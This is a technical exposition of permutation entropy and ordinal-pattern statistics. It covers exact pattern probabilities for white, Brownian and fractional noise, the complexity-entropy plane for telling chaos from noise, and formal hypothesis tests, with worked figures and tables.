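Three independent draws from one continuous distribution are equally likely to fall in any of the six possible orderings. Each pattern in white noise therefore has a probability of 1/6, so H = 1. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and by the same argument H = 1 for patterns of any length.

The argument requires independence, and zero autocorrelation is not enough. The logistic map has a flat spectrum, but its pattern probabilities are 1/3 for 123, 4/15 for 231, 1/5 for 312, 2/15 for 213, 1/15 for 132 and 0 for 321, which gives H = 0.831.

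For Brownian noise, Mateos Roig, Zunino and Olivares (2026), in *Unveiling Amplitude Distributions via the Ordinal Language of Random Walks*, derive the probabilities at D = 3 from symmetry alone. Each increment is a rise or a fall with probability 1/2, independently of the one before. Two rises (123) therefore have a probability of 1/4, and so do two falls (321). A rise followed by a fall also has a probability of 1/4, but this case covers two patterns. If the fall is smaller than the rise, the third value stays above the first and the pattern is 132. If the fall is larger, the pattern is 231. Both sizes come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be the larger, and each pattern has a probability of 1/8. The same reasoning gives 1/8 each for 213 and 312. Hence

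H = (½ ln 4 + ½ ln 8) / ln 6 = 1.733/1.792 = 0.967

The derivation does not assume that the shocks are Gaussian. At D = 3, a random walk with very large jumps has exactly the same pattern probabilities as a Gaussian one, provided that its shocks are independent, symmetric and continuous.

Fractional Brownian motion, whose increments are correlated, has a closed form too. Two successive increments have a correlation of ρ = 2^(2h−1) − 1, and two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. After some trigonometry, this becomes the formula that Mohr, Wilhelm and Möller, in *On the Behaviour of Weighted Permutation Entropy on Fractional Brownian Motion*, take from earlier work by Bandt and Shiha:

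- probability of 123, and of 321: u = (1/π) arcsin(2^(h−1))
- probability of each of the other four patterns: (1 − 2u)/4

At h = 0.5, u is 1/4, as expected. At h = 0.7, the correlation is 0.32, u is 0.302, each of the other patterns has a probability of 0.099, and H is 0.915. As h approaches 0, the motion reverses more strongly, u approaches 1/6 and H approaches 1, so the pattern frequencies approach those of white noise.

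Weighting widens the entropy gap between white and Brownian noise. White noise still has a weighted entropy of 1, because a window's variance does not depend on the order of its values. But in a random walk, windows with two moves in the same direction tend to have higher variance. With Gaussian shocks, weighting raises the share of each monotone pattern from 25% to 33% and lowers the entropy at D = 3 from 0.967 to 0.877. In simulations of 20,000 values, Mohr and colleagues found that weighted permutation entropy also declines faster than ordinary permutation entropy as h increases.

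The lag makes no difference for any of these motions because they are self-similar. Every tenth value of a Brownian path, for example, forms another Brownian path on a larger scale. Other series can look Brownian at one lag and white at another. If each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a fresh Gaussian shock, H at D = 3 is 0.970 with τ = 1, almost the Brownian value, and 0.9998 with τ = 50. Computing H at several lags can therefore reveal a slow return to the mean that could be missed at a single lag.

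### Four values at a time

There are 24 patterns at D = 4, and Bandt lists their exact probabilities for Brownian noise, some of them rounded here.

| Patterns | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| 1234, 4321 | 1/8 |
| 1243, 2134, 3421, 4312 | 1/16 |
| 1324, 4231 | 1/24 |
| 1342, 2431, 3124, 4213 | 0.035 |
| 1432, 2143, 2341, 3214, 3412, 4123 | 0.027 |
| 1423, 2314, 3241, 4132 | 1/48 |
| 2413, 3142 | 0.015 |

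Some entries follow from similar reasoning to before. Pattern 1423 occurs when a rise is followed by a smaller fall and then a still smaller rise. The three signs have probability 1/8 and the three sizes fall in this order with probability 1/6, so the pattern has probability 1/48. Mateos Roig and colleagues show that symmetry determines 12 of the 24 probabilities in this way. The other 12 depend on the distribution of the shocks, so the decimals in the table apply only to Gaussian shocks. Patterns at this order therefore contain some information about the sizes of the increments, even though ranking discards the sizes of the values.

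For Brownian noise, H is exactly 1 at D = 2, where the only patterns are a rise and a fall, 0.967 at D = 3, and 0.939 at D = 4 (0.938 when calculated from the rounded probabilities). H falls even though the process is the same, because a random walk can move farther from its starting point in a longer window, which makes the pattern frequencies more uneven. An H of 0.95 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing D, and comparisons are valid only at the same order.

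Bandt compared the table with 8,497 daily prices of American crude oil from 1986 to 2019. The most common patterns, 1234 and 4321, had frequencies near 1/8, and the rarest, 3142, stayed below 1.5%. The frequencies were similar at all lags from 1 to 10 days. An analyst needs a formal test to judge whether such a match is close enough.

### H and the direction of the next change

Many researchers read H as a measure of how hard a series is to forecast. Xu and colleagues describe Samuel Scarpino and Giovanni Petri's method, which defines the predictability of an epidemic as 1 minus its lowest permutation entropy over a range of orders and lags. For weekly measles counts, they take closeness to white noise as a sign that forecasts from the series alone will perform worse. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, also use 1 − H to approximate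 the information that the past contains about the present.

White noise has the maximum H of 1, but the direction of its next change is still partly predictable from the direction of the last one. A rise begins three equally likely patterns, 123, 132 and 231, and two of them continue with a fall. By symmetry, two falls in three are followed by a rise, so guessing a reversal every time is right 67% of the time.

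In Brownian noise, the next step is equally likely to go up or down, so no rule can predict its direction with more than 50% accuracy. Yet its permutation entropy H is lower than that of white noise, which under the usual interpretation would make Brownian noise more predictable. At h = 0.7, the best guess is that the last direction will continue, which is correct with probability 2u, or 60%.

| Series | H at D = 3 | Best guess | Success rate |
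|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1.000 | Reversal | 67% |
| Fractional Brownian motion, h = 0.3 | 0.990 | Reversal | 58% |
| Brownian noise | 0.967 | None | 50% |
| Fractional Brownian motion, h = 0.7 | 0.915 | Continuation | 60% |
| Fractional Brownian motion, h = 0.9 | 0.781 | Continuation | 77% |

As H falls from 1, the success rate first drops, reaching 50% at H = 0.967, and then rises again. This value has no special role in the definition of H. H measures the distance from white noise, where all patterns are equally frequent. Since white noise is not the case where directions are hardest to guess, H does not measure the difficulty of guessing them.

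Using more past values can raise the success rate above 67%. A forecaster who ranks the latest four values of white noise, and guesses a fall when the last of them is in the upper half and a rise otherwise, is right 70% of the time. As the number of values grows, the rate approaches 75%, which is the success rate of a forecaster who knows the median of the noise.

Even if H is meant to measure the predictability of values rather than directions, it gives the right score for white noise but not for Brownian noise. The past of white noise doesn't improve on the long-run mean as a forecast of the next value, so H = 1 is correct. For Brownian noise, 1 − H is about 3% at D = 3 and 6% at D = 4, whereas the gain from the best one-step forecast of the level is 97.5% or 0%, depending on the reference forecast.

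### Uncertainty per new value

H measures how varied the patterns are, but forecasting depends on how much uncertainty remains once the past is known. A series that alternately rises and falls has as many rises as falls, so H = 1 at D = 2, yet its next direction is certain. Unakafov and Keller (2014), in *Conditional entropy of ordinal patterns*, give a similar example with windows of four values. A periodic series repeats four patterns in a fixed order, so H is ln 4/ln 24 = 0.44, even though each pattern has only one possible successor.

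The entropy rate measures this as the average uncertainty about the next value given the whole past. Garland and colleagues divide the information in the present value into redundancy, which the past already contains, and the entropy rate, which is the remainder.

Researchers approximate the entropy rate from ordinal patterns in two ways. Bandt and Pompe subtract the unnormalised permutation entropy at order D − 1 from that at order D, which gives the information added by ranking one more value among its predecessors. Unakafov and Keller take the average uncertainty about which pattern follows a given one. They call this the conditional entropy of ordinal patterns, and it is zero in their periodic example.

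The same kind of calculation correctly ranks the noises by how easy it is to guess their next direction. Given the last direction, the uncertainty about the next one is 0.918 bits in white noise, 0.969 bits at h = 0.7 and 1 bit in Brownian noise. Unlike H, this uncertainty rises as the success rate of the guesses falls.

For a deterministic series such as the logistic map, the entropy per value settles at a finite limit as D increases. The limit for the logistic map is one bit, because small errors double at each step on average. Permutation entropy per value approaches this limit slowly: it is 0.918 bits at D = 2 and 1.075 at D = 3, and according to Bandt and Pompe it keeps rising until D reaches 7 or 8, then falls back towards 1. Unakafov and Keller used 4 million values from each of a range of logistic maps, and their estimates of conditional entropy were closer to the true entropy rate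 than those of permutation entropy of the same order.

For noise, the permutation entropy per value has no finite limit as the pattern length D grows. A new value of white noise is equally likely to take any of the D possible ranks when compared with the previous D − 1 values, so it adds ln D to the entropy, which increases without bound. Amigó and colleagues explain that the same divergence affects any random process in which every pattern can occur, and also a deterministic series with a little measurement noise. They define rescaled entropies that stay finite for such processes, and *Group structure as a foundation for entropies* (2025) develops the same approach. These entropies help to classify processes, but an analyst needs the original values to estimate the size of a forecast error.

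For Gaussian series, the entropy rate of the values is ½ ln(2πe·v), where v is the one-step error variance in the Kolmogorov-Szegő formula. White noise and the random walk built from the same shocks have the same v, and therefore the same entropy rate. The two series are equally uncertain one step ahead, although at D = 3, H is 1 for white noise and 0.967 for the random walk.

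## The complexity-entropy plane and the curve of coloured noises

A random series and a deterministic one can have the same permutation entropy. At D = 3, H is 0.831 for both the logistic map and fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.85. In *Discriminating chaotic and stochastic dynamics through the permutation spectrum test*, Kulp and Zunino (2014) report the same problem at D = 4 with a variant of the Hénon map, another standard deterministic system. Its H fell within the range they found for fractional Brownian motion with persistent increments.

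The difference matters to a forecaster because both maps are chaotic, which means that a fixed rule generates every value but small errors grow exponentially. Anyone who finds the rule can forecast a few steps ahead with great accuracy, whereas new shocks in a random series limit the accuracy of even a one-step forecast.

### Noise that passed for chaos

Before ordinal patterns came into use, many researchers looked for chaos with the correlation dimension. They grouped the record into vectors of several values and counted the pairs of vectors closer together than a distance r. In a chaotic system with few variables, this count grows as r^ν, and ν settles at a small value as the vectors get longer, whereas in white noise ν keeps rising. Some researchers therefore took a small, stable ν as proof of chaos.

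In 1989 Osborne and Provenzale showed that coloured noise also gives a small, stable ν. They built their series from sine waves with power-law amplitudes and random phases, so the series follow no rule with few variables. *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (Provenzale, Smith and colleagues, 1992) gives the value of ν for such noise as 2/(α − 1), for α between 1 and 3. Brownian noise (α = 2) therefore appears to have two active variables, and noise with α = 1.5 appears to have four.

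Stationary noise can mislead in the same way. Provenzale and colleagues simulated two random processes with spectra close to 1/f² over a wide range of frequencies, and 4,000 values of each gave ν of about 2.5. With more data the estimate would rise and reveal the mistake, but only slowly. The method is weak because it ignores the order in which the points occurred, some of which ordinal patterns retain.

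### Statistical complexity

Rosso, Larrondo and colleagues (2007), in *Distinguishing Noise from Chaos*, added a second coordinate to H, the statistical complexity C. Let P be the observed pattern frequencies, U the equal frequencies of white noise, and S the Shannon entropy before normalisation. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and U is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

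J(P, U) = S((P + U)/2) − S(P)/2 − S(U)/2

Statistical complexity is the divergence as a fraction of its largest possible value, multiplied by H:

C = H × J(P, U)/J_max

The divergence is largest when a single pattern accounts for every window. With M = D! patterns, this gives the constant in Rosso, Carpi and colleagues (2011), *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity Plane*:

J_max = −½ [((M + 1)/M) ln(M + 1) − 2 ln(2M) + ln M]

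(The formula printed in Pessa and Ribeiro (2021), *ordpy*, which describes a free software package for these methods, has M! in place of M, but the example output there agrees with the correct formula.)

C is 0 for a steady rise because H is 0, and for white noise because the divergence is 0. It is positive whenever H is between 0 and 1. The complexity-entropy plane is the plot of C against H, with white noise in the lower right corner at (1, 0).

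For Brownian noise at D = 3, two patterns have a frequency of 1/4 and four have 1/8. Averaging these with 1/6 gives 0.2083 and 0.1458, and the calculation runs:

- entropy of the average: 1.7767
- average of the two entropies: (1.7329 + 1.7918)/2 = 1.7623
- J = 0.0144 and J_max = 0.4539, so J/J_max = 0.0316
- C = 0.967 × 0.0316 = 0.031

The Brownian point is therefore (0.967, 0.031).

For a given H, C must lie between a minimum and a maximum. It is lowest when one pattern is more frequent than the rest and the rest are equally frequent. It is highest when as many patterns as possible are absent and, among those present, one is rarer than the rest, which are equally frequent. The minima and maxima across all values of H form the lower and upper curves usually drawn on the plane.

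| Series, D = 3 | H | Lowest possible C | Actual C | Highest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brownian noise | 0.967 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Fractional Brownian motion, h = 0.85 | 0.831 | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Logistic map | 0.831 | 0.122 | 0.166 | 0.174 |

The last two series have the same H, but the map lies close to the upper curve and the noise lies much nearer the lower one. The two curves almost meet near white noise, so C adds very little information beyond H there. Many financial and economic series fall in that corner of the plane.

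### The pattern that the logistic map cannot produce

The logistic map x → 4x(1−x) has the same flat spectrum as white noise but never falls twice in a row. It falls only from values above 3/4, where 4x(1−x) is smaller than x. The value after a fall is below 3/4, so the map must rise at the next step.

In *Forbidden patterns and shift systems*, Amigó, Elizalde and Kennel (2007) work out the intervals of starting values that lead to each pattern. Over a long run, a fraction (2/π) arcsin √x of the map's values fall below x, so the frequency of each pattern can be calculated from its intervals.

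| First value | Pattern | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.250 | 123 | 1/3 |
| 0.250 to 0.345 | 132 | 1/15 |
| 0.345 to 0.750 | 231 | 4/15 |
| 0.750 to 0.905 | 213 | 2/15 |
| 0.905 to 1 | 312 | 1/5 |
| None | 321 | 0 |

A missing pattern also rules out every longer pattern that contains it. Amigó and colleagues explain that for maps of this kind the number of patterns that occur grows only exponentially with D, whereas D! grows faster than any exponential. The fraction of possible patterns that occur therefore shrinks as D increases, which is why chaotic maps tend to lie near the upper curve.

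Short records of noise also lack some patterns, because not all of them have had time to appear. Pessa and Ribeiro compared the logistic map with random walks at D = 5 and D = 6, in records of 60 to 6,000 values. The number of missing patterns fell towards zero in the random walks but levelled off in the map. A single count of missing patterns is therefore weak evidence of determinism, and an analyst should check whether the count keeps falling as the record grows.

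Some chaotic maps look like coloured noise at D = 3. The doubling map, for example, doubles each value and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. It has no forbidden patterns of length three. Its pattern frequencies are 1/4 for 123 and 321, 1/6 for 132 and 312, and 1/12 for 213 and 231, which puts it at (0.951, 0.047). Fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.58 is at (0.951, 0.045). These points are too close to tell apart on a plot of ordinary size, so an analyst looking for determinism needs a larger D.

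### Where noise and chaos fell in 2007

Rosso and colleagues used D = 6, which gives 720 possible patterns, and ten series of 32,768 values from each system. Their chaotic systems included the logistic, skew tent and Hénon maps, successive minima of the Rössler oscillator, and three Schuster maps, which alternate between calm stretches and chaotic bursts. For comparison, they generated fractional Brownian motion, fractional Gaussian noise, and noises with spectra from 1/f⁰ to 1/f³.

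| Series, D = 6 | H | C |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic maps | 0.45 to 0.7 | Near the upper curve |
| Schuster maps | Below 0.6 | Somewhat lower than the other chaotic maps |
| Noises from 1/f⁰ to 1/f³ | 0.45 to 1 | About midway between the curves |
| Fractional Gaussian noise | 0.97 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Brownian noise | About 0.9 | About 0.18 |

As the spectrum steepens, the coloured noises trace a curve that starts at the white-noise corner and runs up and to the left. An analyst can check whether a new series lies on this curve or above it. This comparison is meaningful only if the series and the curve use the same D, because C changes with D even for the same process. For Brownian noise, C rises from 0.031 at D = 3 to about 0.18 at D = 6.

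Pessa and Ribeiro repeated much of the experiment and obtained the same layout. In their results, fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.9 and one of the Schuster maps had nearly the same H but clearly different C.

Rosso and colleagues also concluded that the plane distinguishes Gaussian from non-Gaussian noise, because their fractional Gaussian noise and their 1/f noises, built from uniform random numbers, followed slightly different paths. But a difference in distribution can't explain the small gap at the white-noise end. Independent values produce every pattern equally often whatever their distribution, so both points should be at exactly (1, 0). The gap must come from sampling or from how the series were generated.

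These systems were noise-free textbook models, but real measurements contain noise. Sapienza (2026), in *Noise Effects on Ordinal Pattern Statistics via Majorization*, proves which way measurement noise moves a point. The theorem applies when the noise is independent from one reading to the next and the sizes of the gaps between the true values in a window do not depend on the order in which those values occur. The noisy pattern frequencies are then a weighted average of rearranged versions of the original ones, so they are more even. H rises and C/H falls, so the point moves right and below the line from the origin through its old position.

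For the logistic map at D = 3, C/H is 0.20. The Brownian point has a higher H and a C/H of only 0.03, so it lies inside the region this rule allows for a noisy logistic map. An analyst who finds a series at the Brownian point can't use the rule to exclude chaos hidden by measurement noise.

### Measuring the gap from the noise curve

Judging by eye whether a point lies on the curve is unreliable. *Discriminating chaotic and stochastic time series using permutation entropy* (Boaretto, Budzinski and colleagues, 2021) replaced this judgement with a calculation. The team generated 50,000 series of coloured noise, each with about a million values and an α between −1 and 3. They trained a small neural network on 40,000 of these to estimate α from the 720 pattern frequencies at D = 6. Its average error on the remaining 10,000 was about 0.01.

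To test a new series, they feed its pattern frequencies to the network, generate coloured noise with the α that it returns, and compare the two permutation entropies:

gap = |H of the noise − H of the series| / H of the noise

The network is needed because H alone is not enough to choose α for the comparison. For almost any value of H, some coloured noise has exactly that value, so choosing α to match H would make the gap zero for both chaos and noise.

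| Series | α returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (Gaussian, uniform or Cauchy values) | −0.01 | Below 0.0001 |
| Ordinary Brownian motion | 1.74 | 0.005 |
| Doubling map | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Lorenz system, successive maxima | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Logistic map | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Schuster map | 1.36 | 0.39 |
| Skew tent map | −0.14 | 0.53 |

The gap separates all five chaotic systems from the noises, including the doubling map, which D = 3 could not separate from them. For the chaotic systems, the α in the table is not a spectral slope. The logistic map has a flat spectrum, yet the network returns 0.82, because it was trained only on coloured noise and gives the α of the closest match.

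Ordinary Brownian motion should have α = 2, but the network returns 1.74. This is probably because the training series follow a power law all the way to the highest frequency, whereas the spectrum of a random walk flattens there. At τ = 1, ordinal patterns depend heavily on these fast fluctuations. If a series follows 1/f² exactly up to the highest frequency, its successive increments have a correlation of about 0.17, while those of a random walk have none. For power-law series, this correlation disappears at α of about 1.7, close to what the network returns. Brownian noise should therefore give about 1.74 with this method, and that value is not evidence that the increments tend to reverse.

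On measured data, the gap was about 0.55 for a chaotic electronic circuit and 0.20 for a chaotic laser. It was close to zero for the brightness of a star, heartbeat intervals, the timing of human steps, and sunspot numbers.

The method can miss structure that would help with forecasting. Boaretto and colleagues found that the gap shrinks towards zero when many independent chaotic signals are added together, even though each follows a fixed rule. It also vanishes when noise makes up more than about half of the mixture. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Temporal Correlations in Time Series Using Permutation Entropy* (Boaretto, Budzinski and colleagues, 2021), also reports a gap near zero for a map that multiplies each value by 10 instead of 2 before dropping the whole-number part. Anyone who knows the map's present value precisely can calculate the next one, but its pattern frequencies are as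 even as those of white noise.

The method can also fail on periodic signals with added noise. Slow, regular cycles are among the easiest signals to forecast, but in the follow-up they looked like coloured noise even when the added noise was very weak. Fast cycles still looked deterministic when noise made up as much as 35% of the mixture. Six successive values cover only a small part of a slow cycle, so small fluctuations can easily change their order.

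### Comparing patterns one by one

H and C share a blind spot: both stay the same if two patterns exchange frequencies. They measure how unevenly the windows are spread over the patterns and ignore which patterns are common. The permutation Jensen-Shannon distance, from Zunino, Olivares and colleagues (2022), *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance*, avoids this by comparing the frequencies P and Q of two series pattern by pattern:

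distance = √(J(P, Q)/ln 2)

The distance is 0 when the two series have identical pattern frequencies and 1 when they have no patterns in common. At D = 3, the distance from white noise is 0.14 for Brownian noise and 0.36 for the logistic map. The distance between the logistic map and fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.85 is 0.50, although the two have the same H and differ by only 0.03 in C. Much of this distance comes from the pattern 321, which makes up 36% of the windows in the noise and never occurs in the map.

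The choice of reference series affects which kinds of noise can be told apart. Zunino and colleagues compared fractional Gaussian noise with shuffled copies of itself, which have the same values in random order. Persistent noise, where high values tend to follow high ones, and antipersistent noise, where high values tend to follow low ones, lay at similar distances from their shuffled copies. Rosso and colleagues had likewise found that the two kinds almost coincide on the plane. But when Zunino and colleagues measured the distance directly between the two kinds, they could distinguish them clearly, which matters to a forecaster because the two kinds call for opposite forecasts.

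Two records of the same process never have exactly the same frequencies, so the distance between them is not zero. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the record length. Zunino and colleagues therefore used the distance between two shuffled copies of the same record as a baseline. A formal test would also need to allow for how much that baseline varies.

The same distance can compare a series with itself run backwards. A linear Gaussian series has the same pattern frequencies in both directions in the long run. For the logistic map, no pattern occurs in both directions at D = 5 or D = 6, so the distance takes its maximum value of 1. A difference between the directions rules out linear Gaussian noise, but it does not establish determinism. Zunino and colleagues also found such a difference in a series where each value was 0.3 times the previous value plus a uniform random shock.

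### Following a series across lags

A plot at one lag shows the series at one time scale. Zunino, Soriano and Rosso (2012), in *Distinguishing chaotic and stochastic dynamics from time series*, computed H and C at many lags and joined the points. Fractional Brownian motion stays at one point because it is self-similar. They also added white measurement noise to a chaotic series from the Mackey-Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on an earlier value, and the points formed a clockwise loop. At short lags the noise dominated, and the point was near the white-noise corner at (1, 0). At intermediate lags the effect of the deterministic rule became visible, and C reached a peak. At long lags the values in a window were no longer related, so the point moved back towards the white-noise corner.

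A little measurement noise also changes the result for Brownian noise. When Zunino and colleagues added white noise with a standard deviation only 1% of the signal's, the Brownian series no longer stayed at one point as the lag changed, and its short-lag points moved towards (1, 0). Movement across lags may therefore appear even in a series with no deterministic rule.

They treat a peak in C, together with a rising H, as necessary but not sufficient for chaos. Smooth random series also show this pattern. If such a series is sampled often enough, nearly every short window is a steady rise or a steady fall, which at D = 6 gives H of about 0.11 and C of about 0.10. At very long lags the values are nearly independent, so H is near 1 and C near 0. In between, H has to pass through intermediate values, where even the lower curve is well above 0.10, so C must peak.

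This weakens one of their applications. They analysed more than two years of US Geological Survey flow readings from the Grand River in Michigan, taken every 15 minutes. C peaked at a lag of two hours, and they suggested that the flow might be chaotic. River flow changes smoothly over 15 minutes, so a smooth random process could produce the same peak. For daily prices of crude oil and gold, H fell and C rose as the lag increased, and they concluded that both prices follow random rather than chaotic dynamics.

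### What a point on the noise curve means

A series that falls on the curve of coloured noises shows no sign, at the chosen D and τ, of a deterministic rule with few variables, but such a rule may still exist. Provenzale and colleagues warned that any method of this kind will classify chaos with enough active variables as randomness, and Boaretto's experiments with sums of chaotic signals support this.

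The result also doesn't show that the series is hard to forecast. The curve consists of correlated noises, and linear forecasting models use correlation. Fractional Gaussian noise with α = 0.6 lies at about (0.996, 0.003) at D = 3, very close to white noise. Yet knowing only its last value reduces the variance of the next one by 26.6%, compared with 0% for white noise.

Boaretto and colleagues, for example, found almost no gap between daily sunspot numbers and coloured noise with α of about 2, so they classed the numbers as stochastic. But sunspots rise and fall in a cycle of roughly 11 years, so astronomers can predict with some confidence, years ahead, when the Sun will be active or quiet.

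## Testing a series formally against a noise model

A finite record of noise rarely falls exactly on the reference point for that noise. At D = 3, Brownian noise has a long-run H of 0.967, but 95% of random walks with 250 windows give an H between about 0.943 and 0.991. A stationary series in which each value is half the previous one plus a fresh Gaussian shock has a long-run H of 0.991, so a short record of it could easily be mistaken for a random walk. A small distance from a reference point means little until the analyst knows how much records of that length vary.

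A formal test takes this scatter into account. The analyst states a null hypothesis, a definite claim about the process behind the series, and chooses a statistic such as H in advance. The sampling distribution is the spread of values the statistic would take over many records of the same length if the null were true. A test at the 5% level rejects the null when the observed value falls among the most extreme 5% of that distribution. The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. Power depends on the length of the record and on the process that actually generated the series.

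### Four null hypotheses

"It looks like noise" can refer to at least four nulls, with different consequences for a forecaster.

| Null hypothesis | Best forecast if it is true | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | The mean | The past carries some information about the next value, but perhaps only about its variance |
| Random walk with independent increments | The last value, plus any steady drift | The increments depend on one another or their distribution changes, but their mean may still be impossible to forecast |
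| Linear Gaussian process with the observed spectrum | A linear forecast, which may be very accurate | A nonlinear model might do better, or only the volatility may be forecastable |
| Power-law noise with the fitted α | A linear forecast with the skill that α implies | The skill calculated from α no longer applies, and the true skill may be higher or lower |

A series can satisfy some of these nulls and violate others. Persistent fractional Gaussian noise satisfies the third and fourth but violates the first. The dollar–euro rate violates the second because its volatility changes, although its last value is still a good forecast.

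### Simulating an envelope

The most flexible way to get a sampling distribution is to simulate it. To test the level of a series against a random walk, an analyst can:

1. calculate H, C and α, with D, τ and the range of frequencies fixed in advance;
2. build an artificial walk of the same length by drawing increments at random from the observed ones and adding them up;
3. round the walk to as many decimals as the data have, and calculate the same three statistics;
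4. repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times;
5. take the middle 95% of the simulated values of each statistic as its envelope.

If k of the 999 walks lie at least as far from the centre as the data, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. Testing against three separate envelopes raises the chance of a false rejection to as much as 15%. Widening each envelope to the middle 98.3% brings that chance back to 5% or less.

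The other nulls need different simulations. To test for independence, the analyst shuffles the values themselves. To test against power-law noise, the analyst generates series with the fitted α and refits α to each one, because the α of the data is itself an estimate. This procedure turns the gap that Boaretto and colleagues measure between a series and its closest coloured noise into a test.

### Formulas for the scatter of H and C

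For some nulls, a formula can replace the simulation. *Asymptotic distribution of the statistical complexity under the multinomial law* (Rey, Frery and Gambini, 2025) treats successive patterns as independent draws, but they are dependent because overlapping windows share values. After two rises, for example, the next window must begin with a rise. In white noise at D = 3, the overlap reduces the average shortfall of H below 1 by about a third, so a test that ignores it rejects the null too rarely.

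Silbernagel and Weiss (2025) allow for the overlap between windows in *The Joint Asymptotic Distribution of Entropy and Complexity*. For a random walk at D = 3, their standard errors are 0.193/√N for the entropy H and 0.173/√N for the complexity C, where N is the number of windows. With 1,000 windows, these are 0.006 and 0.005. For independent values, the 5% limit for H is about 1 − 2.5/N, so with 1,000 windows an H below 0.9975 rejects independence.

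The table below shows how a test of independence based on H and C together performed on simulated data, with 10,000 records for each entry. The second column gives the share of variance that the best linear forecast removes.

| Series | Linear R² | Rejections, n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 0% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Half the previous value plus a shock | 25% | 25% | 61% | 93% | 100% |
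| Shock plus 0.8 times the square of the previous shock | 0% | 16% | 34% | 60% | 89% |
| Exponential shock, plus the previous value 15% of the time | 2% | 24% | 52% | 83% | 99% |

The sizes are close to the intended 5%. But with 100 values the test misses the second series three times in four, even though a simple model would remove a quarter of its variance. Power also doesn't show how well a series can be forecast, since the test detects the last series almost as often as the second, although forecasting reduces its variance far less. The third series has a flat spectrum, so a linear forecast gains nothing, but a forecaster who knew the previous shock could remove 56% of the variance.

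Adding C to H barely changed the power. Silbernagel and Weiss prove that, in large samples of white noise, the two statistics fall on a straight line, which at D = 3 is very nearly C = 1 − H. For a random walk the line is C = 0.896 − 0.895H. A confidence region for Brownian noise at D = 3 is therefore a short line segment rather than an ellipse, so finding both H and C close to the Brownian point is a single piece of evidence.

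An analyst can compute a confidence interval for H without choosing a particular noise model. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for the Permutation Entropy* (2017) estimates from the data the probability that each pattern follows another, generates artificial pattern sequences with those probabilities, and uses them to estimate the bias and variance of H.

Weiß and Amigó (2026), in *Transcripts and Algebraic Distances in Time Series*, get more power from ordinal patterns of three values by comparing each pattern with the next. One of their statistics is the average number of swaps of neighbouring ranks needed to turn one pattern into the next, which is 11/6 for independent values. In simulations where each value was 0.5 or −0.5 times the previous one plus a shock, the test based on this statistic was nearly as powerful as the usual autocorrelation test. When they shifted 10% of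 the values up or down by 10, the autocorrelation test lost almost all its power, while the ordinal tests kept much of theirs. All the tests had moderate power at best when only the variance depended on the past.

They also tested monthly temperatures in Hamburg from 1936 to 2024, after subtracting the value a year earlier from each one. The swap test clearly rejected independence (p = 0.002), while permutation entropy only just did (p = 0.050). The correlation between successive values was 0.225, so predicting each value from the previous one would remove about 5% of the variance. Independence was already doubtful before the tests, because subtracting independent values twelve months apart creates a correlation of −0.5 at a lag of twelve. That correlation cannot be detected from patterns of three successive months.

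With enough data, tests almost always reject the noise model. *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series* (2022) describes 504,500 tests of independence on one night of brain recordings, each using 15,360 values. Permutation entropy rejected independence at the 99.9% confidence level in all but nine of them. A small p-value from so many values is a very poor guide to how much a forecast could gain.

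### A random walk as the reference

For a price or any other wandering level, the distance from white noise that 1 − H measures is uninformative, since nobody expects the level to be white noise. DeFord and Moore (2017), in *Random Walk Null Models for Time Series Data*, replace the reference. If p is the observed frequency of a pattern and q its frequency in a random walk, their measure is

divergence = (1/ln D!) Σ p ln(p/q)

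Setting every q to 1/D! gives back 1 − H. To find q, the method draws steps at random from the observed increments and adds them up to form a very long walk. This keeps the distribution of the increments but destroys any dependence between them. The method then simulates 400 walks as long as the data and compares the data's divergence with the mean and standard deviation of theirs.

For 2,000 daily closing values of the S&P 500, the squared differences between observed and expected frequencies at D = 4 add up to 0.0213 when the reference is white noise, but only 0.0018 when it is a random walk with normally distributed steps matched to the index. Using a random walk as the reference also helps with weather data. Daily temperatures in Mexico City have an H of 0.965 at D = 4, close to the 0.942 of a simulated walk, but they diverge from a random walk clearly more than the S&P 500 does.

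DeFord and Moore's validation measure asks whether any random walk could fit, whatever the distribution of its steps. It relies on a symmetry: independent steps are equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping the two steps of pattern 132 gives 213, so these patterns must be equally frequent in every random walk. The same goes for 231 and 312. They sort all patterns of a given order into groups that must have equal frequencies, and add up the deviations from the group averages:

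g = Σ |frequency of a pattern − average frequency in its group|

For the logistic map at D = 3, the patterns 132 and 213 have frequencies 1/15 and 2/15, and 231 and 312 have frequencies 4/15 and 3/15. Each frequency differs from its group average by 1/30, so g = 0.13. For a random walk, g tends to 0 as the record grows.

g also tends to 0 for white noise, so a value near zero does not identify a random walk. The measure also leaves out steady rises and falls, because each is alone in its group. DeFord and Moore therefore add a second check. If steps are independent, the frequency of three rises in a row should equal the cube of the frequency of a single rise. A higher frequency indicates momentum, which a forecaster could use directly.

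### Turning points and the balance of rises and falls

Bandt prefers two quantities that are easier to interpret than a full set of pattern frequencies. The turning rate is the share of interior points that are local peaks or troughs. It is 2/3 for white noise and 1/2 for Brownian noise. The up-down balance is the share of rises minus the share of falls, and is 0 for both.

In Brownian noise, both counts behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. For a record of n values, this gives two simple statistics:

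- z = 2√(n − 2) × (turning rate − 1/2)
- z = √(n − 1) × (up-down balance)

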